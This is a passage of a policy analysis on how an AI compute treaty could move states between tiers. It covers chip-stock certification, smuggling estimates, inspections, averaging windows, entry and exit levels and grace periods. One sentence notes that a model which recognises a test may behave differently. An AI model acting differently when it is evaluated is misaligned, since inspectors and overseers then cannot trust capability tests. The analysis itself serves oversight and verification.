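The EU's AI Act has a version of this for individual models, set out in the European Commission's *Article 52*. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks after a model meets the Act's test for high-impact capabilities, or after it becomes known that the model will meet it. Training compute is the basis for presuming that a model meets the test. The model then goes into the stricter class unless the Commission accepts the developer's argument that it exceptionally poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also put other models in that class on wider criteria, including after an alert from a scientific panel.

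If the final decision depends on capability, the rule shares the weakness of an "all" rule, because a state graduates only if it passes both steps. Suppose the parties set the compute trigger low, so that it misses 5% of the states that should graduate and sends 40% of the others to examination. If the examination misses 20% and wrongly flags 10%, the whole procedure misses 1 − 0.95 × 0.8 = 24% and wrongly flags 0.4 × 0.1 = 4%. Getting the misses below 20% would take a better examination, because this one would miss 20% even if the trigger sent every state to it. If examiners with access to training logs and unreleased models missed only 5%, the total would fall to about 10%.

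The examination also takes time. With a trigger at 600,000 H100-equivalents, State M's examination would start just after month 5. If it took six months, it would finish before the state's stock reached a million, but if it took nine, the stock would be about 1.2 million by the end.

The most serious objection is that the examination would leave a state in Tier 2 if it had a huge stock of chips but no strong model of its own. Yet with a million connected H100-equivalents, that state could match Grok 4's training compute in about 15 days.

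A safer version would let evidence of capability bring a state into Tier 3 early, but never keep it out once its stock has passed a million H100-equivalents. This is an "any" rule, but the capability indicator counts only after a proper examination, which should reduce wrongful flags. It also relies only on high capability scores, which are hard to fake. A strong published model or an expert alert should be able to trigger an examination, as well as compute, because an efficient developer might never own 600,000 chips. A state with 100,000 H100-equivalents and a model scoring 160 would then enter Tier 3 after its examination, long before its stock reached a million.

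## Who certifies the data

The thresholds and combinations above take State M's figures as known. In practice, a certifying body has to establish them, and the parties have to agree to accept its findings as fact. The process has five steps: the state declares what it has, the body checks the declaration against other records, inspectors visit sites or test models, the body publishes a figure with its error range, and it certifies that figure as the one that decides the state's tier.

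### From a declaration to a certified figure

A national total is not much use as a declaration. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) cites data from the 2025 China Computing Power Conference that put the country's AI capacity in June 2025 at 788 × 10¹⁸ operations per second at 16-bit precision, or about 797,000 H100-equivalents. Outside estimates for the end of 2025 are more than twice as high. Six months of growth explains part of the gap and smuggled chips may explain another part, but a single total doesn't show which chips it covers. State M should therefore declare every site separately, with its location, its chips by model and number, their owners and its power supply.

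The body can then compare the list with records that State M doesn't control, such as chip makers' sales and other countries' customs data. It can also use electricity supply to spot implausible claims. *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) describes a Bangkok company that reportedly received about $2.5 billion worth of AI servers. The servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, and all of Thailand has only a few hundred.

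Customs records take more care to interpret. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) points out that China records 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan, by value, as Taiwan records going to China. This is partly because China records where goods originate, while Taiwan records where it ships them. A server that travels from Taiwan through Malaysia to China therefore appears in the Chinese figure but not in the Taiwanese one. The trade also includes ordinary servers, but the Malaysian and Indonesian ones average $350,000 to $450,000 each, which suggests that many contain AI chips.

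False shipping documents can defeat this check. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) describes servers being shipped from one Asian country to another with documents that listed them as electric components. Malaysia has required permits for shipments of American AI chips since 2025, and smugglers can avoid the permit by not mentioning the chips.

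Inspectors then visit a sample of the declared sites. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals. Seven include on-site inspectors, seven include a registry of chip locations, and six include challenge inspections, in which inspectors go to a suspicious site at short notice.

Suppose State M declares 40 sites and understates the chips at four of them. If inspectors visit ten sites at random, the probability that they miss all four is

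(30 × 29 × 28 × 27) / (40 × 39 × 38 × 37) ≈ 30%.

With a fresh sample every quarter, this falls to 9% after two quarters and below 3% after three. Random visits to declared sites can't reveal undeclared ones, so the treaty also needs challenge inspections. Inspectors can check a training run by rerunning part of the declared work and comparing the results. To check a model's capability, they have to run tests, although a model that recognises a test may behave differently.

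The published figure needs a record of corrections as well as an error range. In April 2026 Epoch AI found that it had not properly subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips from its "Other" category, which inflated that category by about 1 million H100-equivalents. The error was only about 5% of the world total, but Epoch counts Japanese, French and Gulf companies under "Other", and 1 million H100-equivalents equals State M's Tier 3 threshold.

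Certification makes the published figure binding. The head of the body should decide on technical grounds whether to certify it, because a council that could vote on the figure could block a graduation as easily as one that could vote on the tier. State M could still object afterwards.

### What outsiders can see now

A certifying body would start with poor coverage of the world's AI chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI had located the facilities housing 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips (probably counted in H100-equivalents, since the number matches Epoch's world total in that unit). Epoch looked only for large sites, and its July 2026 list covered about 27%.

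Owners are easier to trace than buildings. Epoch had linked 15.7 million of the 20.2 million to a company. It attributed another 1.1 million to China without naming owners, and 3.4 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could trace much of this remainder, which would leave around a million unaccounted for, a small share of the world's chips but enough to put one state in Tier 3.

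Satellites can reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, which is enough power for roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. A 10-megawatt site needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which look out of place on a building of only 2,000 square metres. A 1-megawatt site can use the same air-cooled equipment as a hospital or a supermarket, and a 100-kilowatt site fits in a 12-metre container. The 10-megawatt limit comes from a single analysis of public images, and intelligence agencies may do better. In that analysis, an automated classifier detected every site above the limit and missed all four below it.

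Those results are for sites that nobody was trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out actively concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think hiding one at the upper end would be difficult. If State M declared 950,000, satellite images alone could not establish that its total was below a million. Electricity records would help, but the body would need utilities to cooperate, and a steady load of 10 megawatts could also come from a smelter, a paper mill or a cryptocurrency mine.

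Direct evidence of chip movements is even more limited. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, documented 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million in total, enough to buy fewer than 700 H100s at more than $20,000 each.

Production figures also vary widely. You et al. collected estimates of Huawei's 2025 output of AI chips that range from 200,000 (US Commerce Department) to about 800,000 (the research firm SemiAnalysis). The low figure may cover only chips made entirely within China. Federal Reserve staff treat the available data on Chinese clusters as a lower bound, because coverage is limited and China discloses little. Secrecy also limits estimates outside China. Epoch AI can only estimate that Google DeepMind's computing power is between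 about 1 million and 2.5 million H100-equivalents, because outsiders don't know how Google divides its chips.

### Smuggled chips in China

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) reports the largest published uncertainty about a country's stock of AI chips. It estimates, with 90% confidence, that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000, about a third of China's total.

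Epoch estimated this range in two ways. The first used export-side evidence, collecting indictments and news reports about diverted or missing chips totaling almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch then adjusted for false allegations, chips that never reached China and undetected smuggling, which gave a median of about 530,000. The second multiplied the likely number of black-market vendors in China by the likely sales of each, which gave a median of about 700,000.

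Most of the uncertainty on the export side comes from not knowing what share of smuggling investigators and journalists have found. Epoch considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible. Simply dividing 300,000 by those shares gives totals of 3 million and 375,000. Two alleged schemes, involving the server maker Supermicro and the cloud company Megaspeed, make up almost 90% of the documented cases. In ChinaTalk's similar model, the Supermicro case alone raised the median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000.

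Now suppose a treaty counted chips by territory and put a state in a higher tier at 2 million H100-equivalents. The documented 300,000 equal about a quarter of what China imported legally or made itself, so that part comes to roughly 1.2 million. The tier then depends on which smuggling figure the certifying body adds:

| Figure used | Smuggled chips | China's total | Position against 2 million |
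|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound | 290,000 | about 1.5 million | below |
| Median | 660,000 | about 1.9 million | just below |
| Upper bound | 1.6 million | about 2.8 million | well above |

ChinaTalk's own count of about 1.8 million chips inside China supports the median less than an independent count would, because both estimates draw on the same earlier study of smuggling by the Center for a New American Security. Nanos and colleagues, who sell data on the chip industry, estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. At 1.1 to 1.6 kilowatts each, that would be roughly 940,000 to 1.4 million H100-equivalents, although their count may extend further into 2026 than Epoch's.

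### Lower bound, median or upper bound

The choice between these figures depends on which mistake is worse. If *p* is the probability that a state is above the threshold, graduation is the better decision when

*p* × cost of missing the state > (1 − *p*) × cost of graduating it wrongly.

The lower bound of a 90% range reaches the threshold only when *p* is 95%. A body that waits for this treats a wrongful graduation as 19 times as bad as a miss. A body that uses the upper bound acts when *p* is 5%, so it treats a miss as 19 times as bad as a wrongful graduation. Using the median gives the two mistakes equal weight.

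In the Chinese example, *p* is about 36% if the smuggling estimate follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, as its range roughly suggests. Graduation would then be right if a miss is at least 1.8 times as bad as a wrongful graduation. Many parties would probably accept that ratio for a tier that mainly brings inspectors, but they might not for one that stops training runs.

The choice also changes how states behave. Under the lower bound, a state gains from secrecy, because refusing inspectors widens the range and pushes its lower end down. Under the upper bound, a state can lower its figure by letting inspectors in, but a rival could raise it with accusations, and a state can't easily prove that it doesn't have a hidden data centre. The median is less extreme, but ChinaTalk's experience with the Supermicro case suggests that one indictment can move it by 30%.

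For State M, suppose the error range runs from 20% below the central figure to 25% above it. The upper bound reaches a million in month 9, the central figure in month 12 and the lower bound just before month 15. Good auditing would make the choice among them matter much less. Dean and Larsen (*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, 2026) think strong auditing could limit the error in AI companies' accounts of their chip use to about 6%, even if the companies tried to cheat. A national count would be harder, but if it reached the same accuracy, State M's three dates would span only about seven weeks.

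The best rule is probably to use the median for a state that gives inspectors full access and the upper bound for one that doesn't. In the example above, China would graduate if it refused access, but would stay below 2 million if it opened its sites and the inspectors found nothing to raise the median.

### Choosing the certifying body

Six kinds of institution could do some of this work.

| Institution | Access | Speed | Independence | Acceptability to rivals |
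|---|---|---|---|---|
| The state itself | full | weeks | none | as a declaration only |
| Chip makers and cloud firms | sales and customer records | days to weeks | weak, since they count their own customers | low outside their home country |
| Independent researchers | public sources | weeks to months | good | moderate |
| National AI security institutes | good at home, limited abroad | weeks | answer to one government | low |
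| International inspectorate | whatever the treaty grants | about a quarter | good with mixed teams | highest |
| Scientific panel | what others provide | months | good | high on methods |

Chip makers know the most about who bought what, but the Megaspeed case shows the trouble with relying on them. Nvidia audited the company in late 2025 at the US government's request. According to Grunewald, Nvidia found about 86,000 of the at least 136,000 chips Megaspeed had imported. After visits to more warehouses, Nvidia reported it had identified "substantially" all of the chips but did not publish how many it found there. Two of the eight data-centre operators that Nvidia had named to officials said they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Megaspeed denies smuggling.

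If Nvidia's later count is right, Epoch's documented cases, which include the missing chips, would shrink by more than a third. But Nvidia was checking a customer that had bought at least $4.6 billion of its servers, and has published nothing that would let others check the count.

Cloud companies have records that would show who rents computing power, but they have been reluctant to share them. ChinaTalk asked all four major American providers how much of their capacity serves companies based in China, and none would answer. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 may reveal some of this information. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence for AI chips if they know that the data centre will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies based in China or other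 countries under a US arms embargo. A chip's total is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. An H100 counts as 989 × 16, or about 15,800 units, so the limit is about 760 H100s.

Data centres already above the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence. The US government will therefore soon know much more about rented chips than any researcher does. China would have little reason to accept a total that its main rival compiled from confidential applications, unless neutral inspectors could see the records too.

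National AI security institutes face a similar problem when they measure capability. CAISI has tested Chinese models, but Beijing is unlikely to accept an American agency's score as binding. Institutes from two rival states could instead test the same model separately, with the certifying body ordering a third test if their results differed by more than the error range.

Both sides have good reason to read independent researchers, who publish their methods and correct their mistakes in public. But these researchers have no right to enter a building, and much of the best data comes from a single organisation, Epoch AI. A scientific panel could settle technical questions, such as how to convert a new chip into H100-equivalents, but it would have no inspectors of its own.

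This leaves an international inspectorate as the best certifying body. Nationals of rival states would count the same racks in mixed teams, so each side would see the count for itself. The panel should set the methods, and chip makers and cloud firms should report directly to the inspectorate instead of through their governments. The inspectorate would take years to build. Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis of enforcement does not cover how the United States and China would check each other.

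### The European fee cases

A careful count can still fail in court if the body adopts its method in the wrong way. The EU's Digital Services Act charges very large online platforms a supervisory fee based on their average number of monthly users. According to SCL's *General Court annuls European Commission's decisions setting supervisory fees*, the Commission adopted general rules for the fee in March 2023, then set the 2023 amounts for Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in decisions that November. The court annulled those decisions because the method for counting users was in them rather than in the general rules.

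Meta and TikTok sued, and the EU's General Court annulled the decisions on 10 September 2025, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Digital Services Act* (2025). Law Society Gazette's *EU court annuls decision on DSA fees* reports that the judges considered the counting method "an essential and indispensable element" of setting the fee. The Commission should have adopted it in a delegated act, a general rule that the European Parliament or the member states can block, rather than in decisions about particular companies.

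The court kept the effects of the decisions in place for up to 12 months so that the Commission could fix the defect. The European Audiovisual Observatory notes that the Commission could do this by adopting a new delegated act or adding the method to its existing rules on fees.

A certifying body would invite the same challenge if it decided, in State M's own case, whether to count chips by territory or by owner. That choice determines State M's tier in month 12, so State M's lawyers would attack it. The parties should adopt the counting method in an annex before anyone applies it, and the body should only apply it. They should also copy the court's temporary solution by letting existing classifications stand for a fixed period while they correct any fault a tribunal finds in the method.

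### Missing and late data

Without a default rule, a state could most easily stay in Tier 2 by sending no data. The EU's Digital Markets Act guards against a similar tactic by letting the Commission designate a company as a gatekeeper on the information available, even if the company withholds its figures.

The first time a state misses a deadline, the body could take its last certified figure and assume its stock has grown as fast as the world total, by 3.3× a year or about 35% a quarter. If State M had 800,000 H100-equivalents in month 9 and then sent nothing, its default figure for month 12 would be about 1.08 million, and it would graduate. A state with 100,000 would get a default of 135,000 and stay in its current tier.

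This default is too weak for a state that stops reporting because it is building much faster than everyone else. After a second missed deadline, or a refusal to admit inspectors, the body should presume that the state belongs in the higher tier. The state could rebut this presumption by supplying the data and letting inspectors confirm them.

The presumption should not cover every state. A country with very few chips may miss deadlines because it has no office to compile the figures. The body could limit the presumption to states where the upper bound of its own estimate reaches the threshold. This would require an estimate for every party, but for most countries import records would be enough to rule out a stock anywhere near a million.

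If a foreign company refuses to report on its data centre in State M, the government can send officials into the building. It can't do the same for chips that its companies rent abroad, which is another reason to count by territory. If the certifying body is late, the state's declaration should count provisionally, but only if the state has let the inspectors in, because otherwise it could gain time by obstructing them.

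### How often the body could certify

Public data on computing power are already updated often. Epoch AI updated its database of chip imports on 12 November 2026 and its sales data on 24 November. But a recent update can still contain old measurements. When Epoch AI introduced its explorer for chip components in May 2026, the quarterly estimates ended in December 2025, a lag of more than four months. A body that relied on such sources could publish every quarter, but its figures would describe a stock that State M had long since exceeded.

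Companies could report much faster. Dean and Larsen propose that AI developers log every use of their chips and publish a summary every two weeks. Each summary would include an estimated error rate, and an outside auditor would check it. They think the basic version is too easy to manipulate, so their schedule depends on the stronger auditing.

Capability data arrive less regularly, because CAISI and METR test only the models they choose, and METR has gone six months without adding a Chinese one. A quarterly capability score would often repeat an old result, so the certifying body should certify capability after a major release or once a developer starts using a new model internally. It can likewise certify training runs when they end.

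Quarterly certification of compute stocks looks feasible if states declare their sites and inspectors check only a sample. A reasonable timetable would allow 30 days for the declaration, 30 for checks and visits, and 15 to publish and certify, which makes two and a half months. In the worst case, a state crosses the threshold just after one measurement and has to wait for the next. If it doubles its stock every nine months, it will be well past a million by the time the body certifies the figure:

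| Measurements | Longest wait for a finding | Stock by then (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|
| Every quarter | 5.5 months | 1.5 million |
| Every six months | 8.5 months | 1.9 million |
| Every year | 14.5 months | 3.1 million |

The inspectorate would need to make quarterly visits only to states near the threshold, probably fewer than ten at first, although the number would rise each time the parties lowered the threshold. A state with 100,000 H100-equivalents is more than two years from the threshold, so a yearly figure is enough until it has about 300,000.

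## Averaging periods, separate entry and exit levels, and grace periods

A certified figure gives State M's stock on one day. The parties still have to decide whether one figure above a million is enough to move State M to Tier 3, how far its stock must fall before it can leave that tier, and how long it has to prepare for Tier 3.

Regulators of banks, listed companies and online platforms use three devices when they classify companies by thresholds. They average an indicator over a set period before comparing it with the threshold. They set the exit level below the entry level, which is called hysteresis. They also allow a grace period between classification and the date on which the new duties bind. Most of the companies under these rules grow by a few per cent a year. An indicator that doubles every nine months would rise much further past the threshold during the averaging and grace periods.

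### How long averaging delays a classification

Averaging prevents a short spike from changing a state's tier. Suppose a state with 800,000 H100-equivalents stores another 300,000 for a foreign buyer during one quarter. A single reading of 1.1 million would put it in Tier 3, but the average of its four quarterly readings would be 875,000.

Averaging also reduces random error. The average of four readings with independent errors has half the error of a single reading. The errors in a chip count are unlikely to be independent, though, because the certifying body would use the same conversion rates and kinds of records each quarter.

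The cost is delay. If a stock *S* grows at a constant rate *k*, its average over the previous *W* months is

average = *S* × (1 − e^(−*kW*)) / (*kW*)

The fraction is below 1 because the average includes older, smaller values. The average therefore reaches the threshold only when the stock itself is *kW* / (1 − e^(−*kW*)) times the threshold. Growing by a factor of *r* takes (1/*k*) ln *r* months, so the average crosses late by

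delay = (1/*k*) ln(*kW* / (1 − e^(−*kW*)))

State M doubles its stock every nine months, so *k* is ln 2 / 9, or about 0.077 per month. For a 12-month window, *kW* is 0.924 and 1 − e^(−*kW*) is 0.603. The ratio is 1.53, and the delay is 5.5 months.

| Averaging window | Delay for State M | Stock when the average reaches 1 million (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.5 months | 1.12 million |
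| 6 months | 2.9 months | 1.25 million |
| 12 months | 5.5 months | 1.53 million |
| 36 months | 14 months | 2.96 million |

With a short window, the delay is a little under half the window, whatever is growing. A bank that grows 5% a year would also cross the threshold about six months late on a 12-month average, but by then it would be only 2.5% over, while State M would be 53% over.

Lowering the threshold for the average would cancel the delay only for states growing at one particular rate. State M's 12-month average reaches 653,000 on the day its stock reaches a million, so a threshold of 653,000 would cancel the delay for State M. But it would also put a state in Tier 3 if its stock had stood at 660,000 for years.

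Requiring two consecutive readings above the threshold filters out a spike with less delay than averaging. State M's quarterly readings would exceed one million H100-equivalents in months 12 and 15, so it would qualify in month 15, with a stock of 1.27 million. A four-quarter average of the same readings would not pass one million until month 18, when the stock would be 1.6 million. The delay depends heavily on the interval between readings. The Digital Markets Act uses three consecutive yearly results, and a treaty that did the same would add at least two years, during which State M's stock would grow more than sixfold.

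Averaging can also reduce the effect of temporary changes timed for the measurement date. RegAlert's *Regulatory Capital Rule* (2026) summarises a Federal Reserve proposal from March to average some of the indicators used to set capital surcharges on the largest American banks, partly to reduce temporary distortions. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026) reports that Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, said on 1 December that the Fed expected to finalise the surcharge framework shortly. For chips, an average of quarter-end readings would not help if a state sent chips abroad for a week at the end of every quarter. The body would need readings on dates that the state couldn't predict.

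None of this applies to the other two indicators, the largest training run and the best score. A model still exists after its training run ends, so the treaty should use both figures without adjustment.

### Why a state would move up and down repeatedly

A stock that grows steadily crosses a fixed threshold once and stays above it. State M takes 2.6 months to grow from 900,000 to 1.1 million, so even a 10% measurement error could leave its tier uncertain for only about one quarter. Repeated changes of tier would therefore need another cause.

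A relative threshold is the most likely one, because the line itself moves. Chips arrive in large batches. By Epoch AI's estimate, the computing power of the Google chips that Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents. Suppose the threshold is 5% of a world total that starts at 44 million and grows 3.3× a year, and a state opens its data centres in bursts:

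| Quarter | World total | State's stock | Share | Above 5%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44 million | 2.3 million | 5.2% | yes |
| 2 | 59 million | 2.3 million | 3.9% | no |
| 3 | 80 million | 4.2 million | 5.3% | yes |

The state goes up a tier, back down and up again without removing a chip. A threshold based on months behind the frontier has the same problem, as seen in China's lag in the summer of 2026.

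Revised estimates can also reverse a classification. In month 12 State M has 1,008,000 H100-equivalents, and a 5% downward correction would reduce that to 958,000. A larger correction to a smuggling estimate could change the classification of a state far from the threshold.

Chips also move between countries. Foreign companies own 250,000 of the H100-equivalents in State M, and if they moved a fifth of those abroad, the total would again be 958,000. They could do this for commercial reasons, such as cheaper electricity, or because State M's government asked them to.

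Finally, the body may change its method, for example by switching from 8-bit computing power to Epoch AI's measure of inference capacity, which grew faster over the past year (4.6× against 2.6×). If the treaty set the two measures equal at the start and the body switched after a year of growth at those rates, the switch would raise a typical state's total by 77%, for example from 600,000 H100-equivalents to 1.06 million. The body should probably publish both series for a year before switching, and the parties should reset the threshold when the switch happens so that the switch alone changes the tier of as few states as possible.

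### How far apart to set the entry and exit levels

Separate entry and exit levels, or hysteresis, prevent small reversals from changing a state's tier. If State M enters Tier 3 at 1 million but can leave only below 850,000, a correction to 958,000 leaves it in Tier 3. Unlike averaging, hysteresis does not delay entry.

The right gap between the entry and exit levels depends on the measurement error. Suppose a state's true stock stays at exactly 1 million, so that it belongs in Tier 3, and the 90% range on each reading is ±10%. If the errors follow a bell curve, their standard deviation is about 6.1%. Each reading then has a 5% chance of falling below 900,000, a 0.7% chance of falling below 850,000, and a 0.05% chance of falling below 800,000.

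The body takes 20 quarterly readings in five years. If each has a 5% risk of falling below 900,000 and the errors are independent, the probability that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The table gives the same calculation for other exit rules.

| Exit rule | Chance that the state wrongly leaves Tier 3 within five years |
|---|---|
| One reading below 1,000,000 | almost 100% |
| Two consecutive readings below 1,000,000 | 98% |
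| Four consecutive readings below 1,000,000 | 48% |
| One reading below 900,000 | 64% |
| One reading below 850,000 | 13% |
| One reading below 800,000 | 1% |
| Two consecutive readings below 900,000 | 4% |

A gap equal to the margin of error is too small if a single reading can release a state. Doubling the gap solves the problem, and requiring a second reading solves it nearly as well. The second reading seems better because it keeps the two levels closer together. The gap should depend on the quality of the data. If the margin of error were ±20%, a single reading below 800,000 would release the state as often as one below 900,000 does here. If good auditing reduced the margin to ±6%, the parties could set the exit level at 940,000.

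If the body makes the same error every quarter, readings will move together and the state will change tier less often than the table suggests. The danger then is that correcting the error could suddenly change the state's tier. It would be sensible to treat a correction like any other new reading, which needs confirmation a quarter later before it can release a state.

A gap between the entry and exit levels can also be unfair. Two states could each have 950,000 H100-equivalents, but only one would have inspectors, because it had once passed a million. A wide gap makes this more common and gives a state just below the entry level a stronger reason to stop there, since even a brief crossing would be hard to undo. If the parties never let states move down, they would not need an exit level.

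A relative threshold would need a much larger gap between the entry and exit levels. When the world total grows 3.3× a year, a state that adds no chips loses 26% of its share in one quarter and 45% in two. The state in the earlier example would drop out even with an exit level of 4%.

### The American rules for companies and banks

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sorts listed companies by public float, the market value of the shares that outside investors hold. A company with a float of at least $700 million becomes a "large accelerated filer" and must file its annual report within 60 days. It leaves that class only when its float falls below $560 million. A company enters the next class down at $75 million and drops out of it below $60 million. In both cases the exit level is 80% of the entry level.

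The SEC's *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026), proposed in May, would replace this system. The SEC says the lower exit levels were meant to stop companies from moving in and out because of small fluctuations, but that they have made the rules too complicated. The current test also depends on the share price on a single day each year. Under the proposal, a company would enter the top class only after two consecutive years with a float of at least $2 billion, and would leave only after two consecutive years below that. Each year's float would be calculated using the average share price over ten trading days.

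A company whose float alternated between $2.3 billion and $1.9 billion would therefore never change class. Companies would also have at least a year's notice of any change. The SEC accepts that investors would have to wait longer for fuller disclosure from a company that had grown.

A ten-day average makes sense for share prices, which can jump for a day, but it would do almost nothing for a count of chips. Waiting a second year for the sake of stability is reasonable for a company's filing deadline, but State M's stock would grow by a factor of 2.5 in that year. A treaty could require consecutive readings, but it should take them a quarter apart and also keep a lower exit level, because a stock that stays near the threshold would still often produce two low readings in a row.

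American bank rules use the same number for entry and exit but apply a stricter test to exit. *Categorization of banking organizations*, a section of the online US federal regulations (eCFR), sorts banks with at least $100 billion in assets into four categories and requires them to check their category every quarter. A bank enters Category III, for example, when its average assets over four quarters reach $250 billion. It leaves only when its assets have been below $250 billion in each of the last four quarters. Other criteria can also put a bank in the category or keep it there.

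A bank with quarterly assets of $240 billion, $245 billion, $255 billion and $265 billion has an average of $251 billion, so it enters. If its assets then fall to $245 billion for three quarters but reach $251 billion in the fourth, it has to start counting quarters below the threshold again. A single high quarter is enough to keep the bank in but usually not to bring it in.

This asymmetry suits a safety treaty, where releasing a state too early is probably the worse mistake. Averaging for entry does not suit one, because a four-quarter average of quarter-end figures would reach the threshold about four months after State M's stock did. The Fed can tolerate that delay because banks grow slowly. It also updates its thresholds slowly. According to EconoTimes, the Fed is drafting a proposal to index the fixed-dollar thresholds in its own regulations every five years, a period in which State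 M's stock would double more than six times.

### ChatGPT's route to the EU's top tier

The EU's Digital Services Act puts the heaviest duties on platforms and search engines that reach at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Services publish their user numbers at least every six months, averaged over the previous six months. The European Commission then designates the service, which has four months to comply. To lose the designation, a service has to stay below 45 million for an uninterrupted year. The Commission has dropped one designation, for the pornography site Stripchat. The company still pursued its legal challenge to the original decision, but the EU's General Court rejected the challenge in October 2026.

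ChatGPT shows how the timing works for something that grows even faster than State M. Its figures cover only the search feature.

| Six months to | Average monthly EU users | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 11.2 million | |
| March 2025 | 41.3 million | |
| September 2025 | 120.4 million | OpenAI had published the figure by 21 October 2025 |
| March 2026 | about 159 million | OpenAI published the figure on 27 April 2026 |
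| September 2026 | 185.6 million | The Commission had designated ChatGPT on 31 August |

The first two figures come from The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU*. Travel Tomorrow reproduced the third from OpenAI's website. The fourth comes from *OpenAI user growth revives questions over classification under EU digital law* (Brandstätter, 2026), and the latest comes from OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*.

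Designation came a little over ten months after the first published figure above the 45 million threshold. That figure was already more than two and a half times the threshold, so measurement error can't explain the wait. The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* gives January 2027 as the compliance deadline, more than 14 months after the figure was published.

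The full delay was longer, because the number of users passed 45 million before any published average did. If the number of users grew at a constant rate between March and September 2025, that rate was about 18% a month, and the six-month average passed 45 million around mid-April. The averaging formula then gives a delay of 2.7 months, so the number of users would have passed 45 million in late January 2025. This estimate is rough, since a new product rarely grows so smoothly.

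| Stage | Approximate length |
|---|---|
| Six-month averaging | 2.7 months |
| Wait for the next published figure | 6 months |
| Commission's assessment | 10 months |
| Grace period | 4 months |
| Total | 23 months |

State M's stock would grow from 1 million to almost 6 million during a delay of 23 months. Quarterly publication would have shown ChatGPT above the threshold about three months sooner.

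The longest stage was legal. In October 2025, a Commission spokesperson said that large language models could fall under the Act but needed "case-by-case" analysis, according to GDN Online. The Act defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites. Because ChatGPT writes an answer instead of returning a list of links, lawyers disagreed over whether the definition covered it. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) argued in February that it did, because the law should classify a service by what it does for its users.

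It is hard to see why designating ChatGPT needed ten months. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that the Commission and OpenAI had both treated it as an online search engine for the Act's general obligations since 2024. They had themselves published options for classifying it three years before the designation. However, ChatGPT was the first generative AI service to come under the Act's strictest rules, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*. The Commission may therefore have wanted a decision that would survive in court.

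An AI treaty could face the same delay if it left open whether a new kind of processor is an AI chip, or whether a cluster in orbit is on anyone's territory. The parties can't list every such case in advance, but they could set a deadline after which a disputed item counts provisionally until the body decides. With such a deadline, ChatGPT would have moved up in weeks.

### What a grace period costs

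A government needs time to pass laws, hire staff and agree procedures with inspectors, and companies need time to change their plans. Without a grace period, a state could be in breach on the day it graduates. But its stock keeps growing while it prepares:

| Rule | Grace period | Growth of State M's stock in that time |
|---|---|---|
| US bank that changes category | 3 to 6 months | 1.3× to 1.6× |
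| Digital Services Act | 4 months | 1.4× |
| US bank that first reaches $100 billion | 12 to 15 months | 2.5× to 3.2× |
| Some large foreign banks in the US | 24 to 27 months | 6.3× to 8× |
| Newly listed company under the SEC's proposal | 5 years | about 100× |

The time banks have to comply varies because the rules count from the start of a quarter. eCFR's *Applicability* (2019) gives a bank until the fifth quarter after it first reaches $100 billion to meet risk management and liquidity requirements, but only until the second quarter after a later change of category. eCFR gives some foreign banks until the ninth quarter. The SEC's five years is, strictly speaking, the minimum time a company must be listed before the heaviest duties can apply, compared with 12 months now.

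A treaty would benefit from the bank rules' distinction between newcomers and existing members. A state that enters Tier 2 for the first time has to set up a register and staff it. State M already has registered clusters and works with outside testers, so it should need less time to enter Tier 3.

A long grace period also encourages companies to rush to train models before any limit applies. If State M's chips were all connected, they could complete more than twenty training runs the size of Grok 4's in a 12-month grace period, at about 15 days each. State M's companies would have good reason to start their largest run as soon as they heard about the classification.

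The delays also add up. Suppose the treaty uses a 12-month average, quarterly measurements, two and a half months for certification and a 12-month grace period. State M's average would first exceed the threshold of one million H100-equivalents at the month 18 measurement, the body would certify this in the middle of month 21, and the duties would apply a year later. By then State M would have about 4.9 million H100-equivalents. Starting the process before the chips are running could shorten the delay.

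### One date for all duties, or several

A uniform grace period is easy to understand and lets a parliament pass one law for one date. It also starts all duties together, which helps because they often depend on each other. Inspectors, for example, can do little until the law gives them a right to enter buildings. If the parties choose a uniform period, it should be short. The Digital Services Act's four months is a fair model, since it covers risk assessments and other demanding work.

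The alternative is to start safety duties at once and costlier duties later. For State M, these could apply from the day of classification:

- visits to clusters that are already on the Tier 2 register
- notice to the certifying body before any large training run
- a pause on runs larger than 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the size of its largest run so far.

Permanent monitoring equipment, stronger physical security and a national licensing system could follow within a year. The difference is large. If the body certifies State M's month 12 figure in the middle of month 15, the timing of the first inspections depends on the grace period:

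| Arrangement | First inspections | State M's stock by then (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety duties at once | month 14.5 | 1.2 million |
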